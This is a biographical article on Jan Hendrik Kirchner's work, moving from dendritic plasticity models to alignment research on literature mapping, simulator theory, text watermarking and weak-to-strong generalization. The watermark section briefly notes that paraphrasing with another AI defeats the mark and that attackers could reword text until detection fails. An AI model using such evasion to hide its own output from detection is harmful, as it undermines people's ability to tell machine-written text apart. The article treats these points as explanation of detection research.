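# Jan Hendrik Kirchner: from computational neuroscience to alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic

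## Training in neuroscience and the doctoral work on dendrites

Jan Hendrik Kirchner is an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Kirchner came to it from computational neuroscience, the study of brains through mathematical models. They did their doctoral research in Frankfurt, and from 2021 to early 2023 they blogged and volunteered on alignment projects. They did alignment research at OpenAI between 2022 and 2024 and have worked at Anthropic since 2024. Most of their alignment work concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually undergo further training to act as assistants. The Foresight Institute's profile page *Jan Kirchner* lists their field at Anthropic as AI alignment and model safety.

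Kirchner has a BSc in cognitive science from Osnabrück and an MSc in neuroscience from Freiburg, according to the author note in *Emergence of synaptic organization and computation in dendrites* (2021), a review article he wrote with Julijana Gjorgjieva for the journal Neuroforum. After these degrees, he entered a Max Planck doctoral programme in Frankfurt and joined the group that Gjorgjieva, a computational neuroscientist, had started at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in 2016. She supervised his doctorate and co-authored all the neuroscience papers discussed here.

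Kirchner's doctorate is from the Technical University of Munich, where Gjorgjieva became a professor. Kirchner submitted the thesis, *Activity-dependent plasticity in the developing cortex* (2022), on 18 May 2022, and the university's School of Life Sciences accepted it on 8 November. The university's repository, mediaTUM, lists the 137-page dissertation under 2023, and the university's *Group Members* page for Gjorgjieva's group also gives 2023 as Kirchner's graduation year. Both probably use the year the thesis was published, not the year it was accepted.

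### Synapses before sight

Neurons send information as brief electrical pulses called action potentials and pass signals to one another through contacts called synapses. Most of a neuron's incoming synapses are on its dendrites, the branches that carry signals to the cell body, or soma. Synaptic plasticity is the strengthening or weakening of synapses in response to neural activity.

Plasticity begins before the senses work. In young mammals whose eyes are still shut, the retina generates its own bursts of activity, which travel across it in waves. Cells that will later respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field therefore fire at about the same time, giving synapses further along the visual pathway patterned input.

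By 2021 experimenters had found that synapses on the same short stretch of dendrite are often active together, a pattern they call synaptic clustering. The features that neighbouring synapses share seemed to depend on the species. In the ferret's visual cortex, neighbours respond to edges of the same orientation. In the mouse they mostly don't, but their receptive fields, the patches of visual space they respond to, overlap. The mouse's dendrites, unlike the ferret's, also have an orderly layout along the whole dendritic tree, with central patches represented near the soma and peripheral ones further out. Kirchner and Gjorgjieva (2021), in *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites*, tried to derive all of these patterns from a single learning rule.

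### From three molecules to one rule

The model starts from three proteins. BDNF strengthens synapses, its immature form proBDNF weakens them, and the enzyme MMP9 cuts proBDNF into BDNF.

If a burst of action potentials reaches one synapse, MMP9 appears only at that synapse. Calcium also enters the dendrite there, but it spreads sideways along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 micrometres. Wherever the calcium arrives, it triggers the release of a mix of 45% BDNF and 55% proBDNF. At the active synapse, MMP9 converts enough proBDNF to BDNF that BDNF dominates, and the synapse strengthens. A nearby silent synapse is exposed to the same mix but has no MMP9, so proBDNF dominates and the synapse weakens. The effect fades with distance, and Kirchner and Gjorgjieva call it distance-dependent competition.

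Synapses that are active together both strengthen, because each has its own MMP9 and adds to the calcium around the other. They don't have to be active at exactly the same time, since calcium decays over about 300 milliseconds and MMP9 over about 600. In the model, when a burst arriving at a synapse is paired with a burst in the receiving neuron, the synapse strengthens if the bursts are less than about a second apart and weakens if the gap is longer. Earlier recordings from the visual thalamus of developing mice had shown the same dependence on timing.

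The full model needs five equations per synapse. Two of the quantities, the protein levels, settle within milliseconds, which permits a shortcut. Write Y for calcium, M for MMP9 and η for the share of BDNF in the released mixture. Once the proteins have settled, BDNF minus proBDNF equals Y × (M + 2η − 1) / (1 + M). For small M this is proportional to Y × (M − offset), where the offset is (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η)). With "post" for the calcium and "pre" for the MMP9, the rule becomes:

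change in efficacy = post × (pre − offset)

Efficacy is the strength of the synapse, "pre" is recent activity at the synapse, and "post" is recent activity in the stretch of dendrite around it. At 45% BDNF, the offset is about 0.09. If BDNF made up half the mixture, the offset would be zero and no synapse could weaken.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the offset is 0.1, an active synapse has a "pre" of 0.5, and it adds 1 to "post" at its own position. With the model's calcium spread, it adds about 0.6 to "post" 6 micrometres away and almost nothing 20 micrometres away.

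| Case | post | pre | Change in efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active synapse, neighbour silent | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +0.40 |
| Silent neighbour, 6 µm away | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.06 |
| Silent neighbour, 20 µm away | 0.004 | 0 | about 0 |
| Two synapses 6 µm apart, active together | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +0.64 each |

A synapse that gains 0.40 from its own burst and loses 0.06 to a single neighbour's still grows. With ten such neighbours, each firing at a different moment, it loses 0.60 and shrinks. Competition depends on crowding in the paper's analysis too: synapses with well-correlated input stabilise at any density, sparse synapses stabilise whatever their input, and dense synapses with poorly correlated input compete until a random subset falls silent and the rest have enough room.

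This agrees with an experimental finding known as "out of sync, lose your link". In recordings of 352 synapses from 11 cells in the developing mouse visual cortex, transmission became less reliable at synapses that fired out of step with neighbours less than 12 micrometres away. Firing out of step with synapses 12 to 24 micrometres away had no such effect. Kirchner and Gjorgjieva's model shows the same contrast between synapses spaced 2 micrometres apart and synapses spaced 20 micrometres apart.

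### Why ferrets and mice differ

To apply this rule to the visual cortex, the two researchers simulated retinal waves and gave each synapse a receptive field with a position, a size and a preferred orientation. Whenever a synapse's efficacy fell below 0.02, the simulation replaced it with one of random orientation elsewhere on the branch. When the receptive fields had the dimensions found in ferrets, neighbouring synapses came to share an orientation over two simulated weeks. About 60% of the original synapses survived throughout, and the replacements settled around them. No clusters formed when random noise replaced the retinal waves. A learning rule that depends on the millisecond timing of single action potentials also produced no clusters, because retinal waves are far too slow for it.

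The same simulation with mouse dimensions produced clusters of overlapping receptive fields, with no shared orientation. Only two numbers had changed: the diameter of the receptive fields, which is 13.4 degrees of visual angle in the ferret and 20 in the mouse, and the scatter of the field centres on one neuron, which has a standard deviation of 5.3 degrees in the ferret and 26 in the mouse. The scatter follows from cortical magnification, the amount of cortex that serves each degree of the visual field. In the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's press release, *Wiring up neural circuits at subcellular precision* (2021), Kirchner attributed the difference between the species to anatomy, saying that the mouse's retina is about half the size of the ferret's and its visual cortex about a fifth the size. Dendritic trees are of similar size in both animals, so a mouse neuron collects input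 from a much larger region of visual space.

This seems to matter because it affects how much a neuron's fields overlap. In the ferret, the scatter is less than half the diameter of a field, so most of the fields on a neuron overlap, and orientation decides whether the same wave drives two synapses together. In the mouse, the scatter is larger than the field, so many pairs hardly overlap and position matters first. Macaques have fields of about 2 degrees and a small scatter, so on this account they should resemble ferrets, and experimenters have reported orientation clustering in them.

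I would be a mistake to read this as three independent confirmations.

The mouse field sizes fed into the model come from the same experimental study as the mouse clustering data used to check it, and three species are few for testing an account with two free dimensions. Still, the type of clustering was not built into the model, and the simulations left out every other difference between the animals.

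To model the layout along the whole tree, Kirchner and Gjorgjieva added the action potential's backward spread to a digital reconstruction of a real cortical neuron. When a neuron fires, the action potential also travels backwards into the dendrites and fades on the way. Synapses near the soma therefore had to match its activity to survive, while distant ones did not. With ferret dimensions, the near branches took on the soma's preferred orientation. With mouse dimensions, the near synapses ended up with receptive fields close to the centre of the soma's receptive field, much as in real mice.

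The simulated mouse neuron matched experiments less well away from the axis of the soma's preferred orientation, where it had more synapses tuned at right angles to the soma than experimenters had found. The paper suggests that the experiments may have sampled too few synapses or that the brain may prune such connections after the eyes open.

Several links in the argument remain untested:

- Experiments on ferrets show that some branches are uniform in orientation and others mixed, but do not show whether the uniform ones lie nearer the soma, as the model predicts.
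- The release of proBDNF at silent synapses is an assumption, since experimenters know little about what controls it.
- Nobody knows whether clusters from early development persist into adulthood, although the paper compares a developmental model largely with adult animals.

In their review, Kirchner and Gjorgjieva judged experiments that follow synapses from early development into adulthood technically infeasible at the time. They also wrote that little was known about the purpose of these synaptic arrangements, and cited an experiment in which removing all of a neuron's basal or apical dendrites left the selectivity of its soma unchanged. The exact molecules matter less to the theory, because any mechanism with the same competition and slow timing would sort synapses in the same way. However, the result is sensitive to the offset, and a shift in it can abolish clustering.

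Kirchner also worked with experimentalists during the doctorate. *How the brain teaches itself to see* (Stein, 2021), a news item from the Bernstein Network for computational neuroscience, reported on a paper about how spontaneous activity adapts in the developing visual cortex. The first author was Marina Wosniack, a postdoctoral fellow in Gjorgjieva's group, and the co-authors included Kirchner and the neuroscientist Christian Lohmann. Posting as jan 2 on the forum LessWrong, Kirchner later used the contrast between species in an alignment note on natural abstractions, the idea that different learning systems arrive at the same broad concepts.

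### Letting the dendrite grow

The 2021 model moves synapses around on a fixed dendrite, but in a real brain the branches grow while the synapses form. *A local activity-dependent learning rule shapes dendritic morphologies and synaptic organization* (Kirchner, Euler and Gjorgjieva, 2022) models both processes together. It came out as a preprint in the month Kirchner submitted the thesis. The final version, *Dendritic growth and synaptic organization from activity-independent cues and local activity-dependent plasticity* (Kirchner, Euler and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal eLife in February 2025 and added Ingo Fritz and André Ferreira Castro as authors.

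The simulation places nine somata on a flat sheet 185 micrometres wide and scatters 1,500 potential synapses among them, in five groups. Synapses in the same group fire together. Each unconnected synapse gives off a chemical attractant regardless of its activity, and dendrites grow towards the nearest source. When a dendrite reaches one, a synapse forms with an efficacy of 0.5, and the 2021 rule governs it from then on. If its efficacy drops below 0.02, the connection breaks and the branch retracts to the next stable synapse, the next branch point or the soma. The vacated site starts to attract dendrites again.

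The model produces three phases without further assumptions. Dendrites first grow quickly and pick up more synapses than they will keep, then lose the poorly synchronised ones, and finally stabilise at about 60 synapses per tree, with growth and retraction in balance. The overshoot occurs because growth is faster than the learning rule. After 9 simulated hours, a dendrite has hardly any preference among the five groups. By 72 hours, usually two groups remain, and a group with a small early lead tends to extend it.

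Changing the share of BDNF in the released mixture changes the shape of the tree. By the formula above, the paper's baseline of 46.5% BDNF gives an offset of about 0.07. Raising the share to 49% lowers the offset to 0.02, and the simulated dendrites grow larger and have denser synapses but lose their selectivity. At 43% the offset is 0.12, and the trees are small, sparse and highly selective. Experiments that exposed real neurons to BDNF or proBDNF had found the same changes in size and density.

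Kirchner and colleagues list a calcium spread of 200 micrometres, compared with 6 in the 2021 model, which complicates the link between the two models. If the simulations used that value, synapses interact across almost the whole dendritic tree, and the resulting selectivity is a property of entire dendrites more than of local clusters.

The paper's claim that the dendrites have "approximately optimal" wiring also needs qualification. The simulated dendrites' total length falls between that of random wiring and the theoretical minimum, and it exceeds the minimum by about the same factor as in a published collection of 13,112 real dendrites. But the researchers also compared their dendrites with artificial trees that trade off total length against short paths to the soma. The best match gave short paths a weight of 0.925, while real flat dendrites usually fall between 0.2 and 0.4. Kirchner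 and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suspect that their simulated branches take detours because they always grow toward the nearest synapse. The model also omits inhibitory synapses, the third dimension and the long apical trunk of many cortical neurons.

eLife attaches standard terms to papers to summarise the assessment of its editors and reviewers. This one carries "important" for the significance of the findings and "convincing" for the strength of the evidence.

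## Blogging and volunteer research on alignment, 2021 to early 2023

Kirchner began writing about AI safety while a doctoral student. They published essays on a Substack blog, On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses, and posted on LessWrong as Jan.

An early example, *Making of #IAN*, describes a personal assistant. Kirchner fine-tuned a large language model on their own notes, continuing its training on that text, and used it in their daily work. They took the idea from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who had asked readers to imagine a copy of themselves that runs on a computer and multiplies their output. In *Making of IAN v2*, a post from 2025, Kirchner recalled building the assistant during a two-week holiday in 2021. It was slow, its output was weak, and the specialised chips it ran on were expensive.

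Alignment was only one of the blog's subjects. In *Applied Mathematical Logic For The Practicing Researcher* (April 2022), Kirchner used model theory, a branch of logic, to define "computational model". Over the next three months they released audio versions of essays on not reading papers, on playing chess under the influence and on inferring what people want from inconsistent preferences.

Inconsistent preferences matter for alignment because developers often train assistants with reward models, which learn from people's ratings to score a model's output. In a LessWrong reply about a reward model they were training, Kirchner discussed what happens if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The reward model gives each item a single number, so its scores cannot reproduce this cycle. Kirchner wrote that occasional inconsistencies average out, but if someone consistently holds the circular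 preference, all three items end up with the same score.

### Mapping the alignment literature

Kirchner's largest volunteer project came out of the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of applicants spend about a hundred hours on a research project. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected the field's writing and looked for structure in it. Kirchner, Logan Smith and Jacques Thibodeau contributed equally, and the other authors were Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, supported Kirchner and Reynolds. The preprint went online as *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) on 6 June 2022, less than three weeks after Kirchner submitted their thesis.

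Alignment researchers share much of their work in forum posts, notes and talks, which spreads ideas quickly but leaves newcomers without an overview. The team copied posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated community site, on 21 March 2022. They extended a 2020 bibliography by hand to cover preprints. They also transcribed recorded talks with a speech-to-text service and paid contractors to clean up the transcripts.

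| Source | Texts |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Alignment preprints on arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Other reports and articles | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

That makes 6,062 texts. For comparison, the team added about 28,250 LessWrong posts (the paper gives both 28,259 and 28,252), 1,679 papers that the alignment preprints cite, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics. They put the total at 89.2 million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), or 53.6 million words.

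The analysis used only the Alignment Forum posts and the preprints. The team joined each title to the abstract, or to the first two to five paragraphs of a forum post, and fed the result to SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns a paper into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They grouped the texts with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the texts, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps. They chose five centres because adding more improved the fit only a little. To name the clusters, they skimmed the articles and looked at who had written the most.

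| Cluster | Concern | Articles | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | S. Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 | S. Armstrong (54) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | J. Steinhardt (20) |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | S. Levine (55) |
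| AI governance | How humanity can manage the transition to advanced AI | 383 | D. Kokotajlo (21) |

The clusters add up to 3,201 articles, but the two sources contain only 2,845 between them. Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the extra 356.

They found that output grew from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Researchers in foundations, values and governance published mostly on the forum, while those in agent and tool alignment published mostly preprints. The five most prolific authors in foundations accounted for up to 45% of its articles, compared with at most 13% in tool alignment. In the forum version, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the team concluded that foundational work was insular and poorly connected to applied research.

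Some of that distance could be an artefact of the different formatting of forum posts and preprints, which the team listed as a source of bias. If SPECTER picks up style along with subject, forum posts will look far from preprints whatever they are about. The team also acknowledged that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about, and that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective. They clustered the texts using all 768 dimensions, which answered one reader's worry that they had used the two-dimensional map shown in the post and so lost most of the information.

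The first count also showed alignment preprints declining after 2019. The team suspected that their outdated bibliography was the cause and trained a classifier to find the missing papers. They used 80% of the 707 alignment preprints and of the 1,679 papers these cite to train it to tell the two sets apart, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning that it scored a random alignment paper above a random cited paper three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing. The team called this good performance. It is fairly modest, although cited papers are often close to alignment themselves and so hard to separate from it. The classifier also reliably rejected quantum physics papers, which is a much easier test.

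The team then scored every paper in arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 that scored above 75%, more than six times the original number of preprints. With these papers included, preprints grew as fast as forum posts. But the team gave no error rate for the additions, and if the classifier wrongly accepts a constant share of papers, the growth of AI research alone would produce a rising curve. The old bibliography probably explains the decline, but the true rate of growth is less certain. The five clusters still occupied separate regions of the map after the additions. The team had not rerun k-means, however, and one member told a reader that doing so might shift the clusters slightly.

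They regarded the dataset as the main product, and hoped the analysis would help newcomers get oriented in the field and funders spot neglected areas. They also built prototypes with the dataset. One used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise articles. Another took the address of a forum post and returned similar posts. In September 2022 a group of software engineers set out to make the dataset searchable, according to *AI Alignment Literature* (2022). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites the analysis.

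### Hebbian natural abstractions

On 22 November 2022, Kirchner and Samuel Nellessen started a series of posts that applied neuroscience to alignment. It was Nellessen's first research project, and Nellessen credited Kirchner with guidance and some of the original ideas.

*Hebbian Natural Abstractions Introduction* contains an imagined conversation in which a person tries to tell a machine that people value trees. If the person points at the trees in the garden, the machine may conclude that only those trees count, or only their exact molecules. Pointing at more trees doesn't help if one of them is papier-mâché. The person cares about real trees, including ones they have never seen, but the concept that picks them out is in the person's head. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, the question of what in the world, or in another mind's model of the world,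 corresponds to a concept in one's own model.

The same difficulty applies to human values. Yet people seldom misunderstand one another about trees, even across cultures. According to Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis, this is because the structure of the world leads people to the same concepts, and it should also lead other kinds of learners to them. If this is right, a machine that formed its concepts as people do might understand "tree" or "happy person" without an exact definition. Nellessen and Kirchner looked for evidence of the hypothesis in the brain.

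*Hebbian Natural Abstractions Mathematical Foundations* starts from Hebbian learning, the principle that neurons that fire together wire together. Take a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, each averaging zero, and synapses of strength w₁ to wₙ. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and each synapse changes according to

τ Δwᵢ = xᵢy − ρwᵢ

Here τ sets the pace of learning and ρ is the rate at which synapses decay. On average, the synapses stop changing when ρw = Cw, where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Such a w is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue ρ. Under further assumptions, w is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This is the first principal component, the weighting of the inputs that preserves the most variation.

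For example, suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8. One eigenvector corresponds to their sum, with an eigenvalue of 1.8, and the other to their difference, with an eigenvalue of 0.2. The neuron comes to respond to the sum, which is what the inputs have in common, and not to their difference.

The rule above is less stable than the post claims, which leaves a gap in the derivation. Synapses grow along any eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds ρ and shrink along the others. In the example, they grow without limit at ρ = 1 and shrink to zero at ρ = 2, and the neuron is steady only at ρ = 1.8. The conclusion still holds because Oja's rule, a variant the post also cites, makes decay increase with the neuron's output and does settle on the first principal component.

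For neurons in the same layer, the post derives connections proportional to the correlation between their activities. This circuit amplifies signals that arrive through several inputs and suppresses signals that arrive through only one, which are more likely to be noise.

Nellessen and Kirchner wrote that this was introductory material in computational neuroscience. The alignment claim requires much more, since a principal component is far simpler than the concept of a tree. Two learners also need inputs with similar statistics to find the same component, and Kirchner's simulated ferrets and mice did not have such inputs. Kirchner's LessWrong note on natural abstractions allows for such differences by proposing that cognitive systems share broad principles, while anatomy, ancestry and environment determine the details.

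A commenter on the introduction brought up anthropological work on how cultures classify living things. Most preliterate cultures apparently have a word for "tree" but none for "plant" or "animal". This suggests that people tend to share the concept of a tree but agree less on more general concepts, and human values are very general.

### A language model as a dynamical system

In late 2022 Kirchner also took part in a seminar on simulator theory, an account of language models by the pseudonymous writer janus. It applies to base models, which are trained only to predict text. In janus's terms, the model is a simulator, like the laws of physics, and the characters and situations in its text are simulacra, like the things those laws produce. In this account, a simulacrum can have goals even though the simulator only predicts.

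The participants hoped to build simulations that reliably produce useful alignment research. They thought a simulator would be safer than an AI with goals because, by default, it would not try to survive. One commenter called the plan wishful thinking, arguing that researchers who leave the hard parts of alignment to a future AI will be no closer to solving them if the plan fails. janus replied that AI would soon be superhuman at many things. Kirchner later worked on automated alignment research at Anthropic.

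On 3 January 2023, Kirchner published a post on "semiotic physics", an attempt to make the theory mathematical. The draft *Semiotic physics* treats text generation as a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule carries one state to the next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program draws one at random and appends it, and the process repeats with the longer text. The participants wanted to apply concepts such as attractors, the states towards which many different starting points lead.

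In their coin-flip example, they allowed ada, a small OpenAI model, to produce only 0s and 1s. Its sequences ended in 0 much more often than in 1, and each flip depended on the earlier ones. After four or five identical tokens in a row, the model predicted the same token again with high probability. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing on a chosen side 20 times in a row, but the model's probability of producing a long run falls much more slowly with length.

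In *A note on semiotic physics*, the pseudonymous metasemi stressed that the physics is only an analogy. A model will simulate Harry Potter casting a spell as readily as an engineer designing a bridge.

Readers found mistakes in both of the post's propositions. The first proposition was that the probability of a path between two given tokens falls steadily towards zero as the path gets longer. A commenter pointed out that the sequence from 1 to 10 is more likely with 8 and 9 than without them. The limit also doesn't have to be zero. If the successive probabilities are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, their product approaches 1/2.

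The original post left the proof of the second proposition as an exercise for the reader, and one reader replied that they could not tell what it was meant to prove. Kirchner apologised: "That wasted people's time and I feel pretty bad about it." A language model had written parts of the post from summaries of the seminar, and janus said the model had also come up with some of the propositions and proof sketches. Kirchner still took full responsibility for the errors.

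They published a revision on 21 February. The first proposition now covers only adding tokens to the end of a sequence, and it assumes that no token's probability exceeds some fixed limit below 1. With a limit of 0.99, the probability of a given 1,000-token sequence is at most about 0.00004. These changes repair the argument, although Kirchner noted that a model stuck in a strong loop might break the assumption.

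The revised second proposition is more doubtful. It equates the total probability of getting from one token to another, over a long enough path, with the probability of the single most likely path. A fair coin is a counterexample. As the sequence of flips gets longer, the chance that the last flip is heads stays at one half, while the probability of any particular sequence shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't account for how quickly the number of paths grows. The proposition can hold when one path dominates, which may be why it seemed to fit a model that keeps repeating 0.

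Kirchner conceded less on terminology. The post calls a single token the state, but several commenters wanted to reserve that word for the whole text, because the model's next prediction depends on all the text it can see. Kirchner replied that the post's usage made the mathematics cleaner, and compared the earlier tokens to the velocity of a moving object. The comparison supports the commenters' view, since physicists normally count velocity as part of an object's state.

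Another objection was to the whole approach. Studying behaviour makes sense in physics, where simple laws produce complicated behaviour, but in a language model the law itself is enormously complicated, so the commenter expected more insight from looking inside the model than from watching its output. In 2025 Kirchner still found the simulator view productive for base models, but wrote that what further training does to them is hard to describe in those terms.

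## OpenAI: detecting AI text, weak supervision and checkable answers, 2022 to 2024

Kirchner was at OpenAI by mid-November 2022, six months after submitting the thesis, but the exact start date is unclear. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI, gave a lecture on AI safety in Austin that month, on 14 November according to Häggström (2022). In the published text, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson credits a working prototype of a text watermark to "OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner". *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*, an episode of the Offspring Podcast by the Max Planck doctoral researchers' network, introduced Kirchner as a member of technical staff on the alignment team.

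### Marking and detecting AI text

With Aaronson's watermark, OpenAI's server chooses each next token pseudorandomly, rather than randomly, from the model's probabilities. A function g, which uses a secret key, assigns a number to each short sequence of tokens, and the server favours tokens that produce high numbers. Nobody without the key can tell these choices from random ones, but OpenAI can use the key to add up g over a whole text and check whether the total is suspiciously high.

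Suppose the model always has two equally likely tokens and g is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The server picks the token with the higher g, which averages 2/3, while g averages 1/2 in ordinary text. After 300 tokens, a watermarked text scores about 200 and an ordinary one about 150. The standard deviation for ordinary text is 5, so the two are very hard to confuse.

Real text gives a weaker signal because the server often has only one sensible token to choose. Aaronson proved a limit on how many tokens detection needs, based on the model's average uncertainty about the next token. A few hundred tokens seemed to be enough with Kirchner's prototype. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls working out the theory soon after arriving at OpenAI, so Kirchner's contribution was probably the implementation.

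Because the score is a sum over short sequences, deleting a few words or reordering sentences leaves most of it intact. Paraphrasing the text with another AI removes the watermark. Aaronson hoped OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), he said the simplest way to let people check a text would be a web page where they could paste it. OpenAI had been wary of this from the beginning because attackers might use the page too, and could presumably keep rewording a text until the page no longer detected the watermark.

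A classifier can be tried on any text, whereas a watermark only works if the company running the model adds it. OpenAI released a classifier on 31 January 2023, after what O'Brien and Gecker (2023) described as weeks of discussion about ChatGPT at schools and colleges. Kirchner is the first author of OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), followed by Lama Ahmad, Aaronson and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment.

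They fine-tuned a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human ones as likely AI-written. At these rates, if a teacher checked 1,000 essays and AI had written 100 of them, the classifier would flag 26 of those and 81 by honest students, so about three out of four accusations would be wrong. Ordinary essays may be easier to classify than the test texts, but OpenAI warned against relying mainly on the tool. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and did much worse in languages other than English. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

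### The Superalignment team

Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Kirchner, whom the Foresight Institute also credits as a contributor to the GPT-4 technical report, did their next two major projects there. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then have that AI solve the rest of the problem. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike expected to hand research tasks to the AI one type at a time, while people concentrated on what it could not yet do.

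OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, but press reports in 2024 said the team never received close to that much. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, and Kirchner also moved there in 2024.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The plan depends on people being able to supervise a system that does the work better than they can. No such system existed to experiment on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Kirchner was one of ten primary authors, with Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar and Jeff Wu. The other two authors were Leike and Sutskever. The paper doesn't list each author's contribution.

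For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. They then used its labels for new examples, including its mistakes, to fine-tune a much larger model, the student. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy's performance, which they call the strong ceiling, shows how well the large model could do with perfect supervision. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" teachers in the paper are small members of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

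Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, then PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, meaning the student has closed half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its teacher and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. It is hard to interpret when the gap is small. With a teacher at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5.

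The experiments covered three kinds of task. For the first, the researchers turned 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most | PGR with this help |
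|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss | Nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to above 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Intermediate models | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without people's ratings | 10 to 20 percentage points higher |

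The student models did better than their teachers in almost every setting. This is surprising because the training rewards them for copying the teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has a good representation of the task from its earlier training, and that the weak labels only need to elicit it.

The confidence loss builds on this idea. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and here it has two parts:

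loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, teacher) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. In effect, the student trains towards a weighted average of the teacher's prediction and its own prediction rounded to yes or no. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.7, the student's prediction rounds to yes, or 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes more confident in its own answer, whereas plain fine-tuning would have pulled it down to 0.3.

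The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student. The improvement would be smaller measured against the figure in the paper's introduction, where plain fine-tuning typically recovers about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. The method is also helped by setting the cut-off between yes and no so that half of each batch of examples counts as yes, which is about right because the researchers had balanced the datasets. They write that setting the cut-off this way usually mattered little but made a large difference in a few cases. For small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

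In chess, the researchers had the teacher train a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on up to the student. This helped in chess, hardly helped on the language benchmarks, and didn't help in reward modelling. But even in chess, labels from very weak teachers made some students worse than the same model without any fine-tuning on puzzles, which could already do the task to some extent.

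Reward modelling is closest to how developers align assistants, and it had the poorest results. The researchers conclude that the usual method, training on human ratings, will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They raised PGR on this task to 30–40%, but only by combining the extra training with a form of cheating, in which they checked the student against the correct answers and stopped training when it performed best. Without those answers, they could not have known when to stop. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse within a single pass through the data, as it picked up the teacher's mistakes.

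*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, reached a similar conclusion. It derived upper and lower bounds on the student's error, found that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and advised against training the student for too long.

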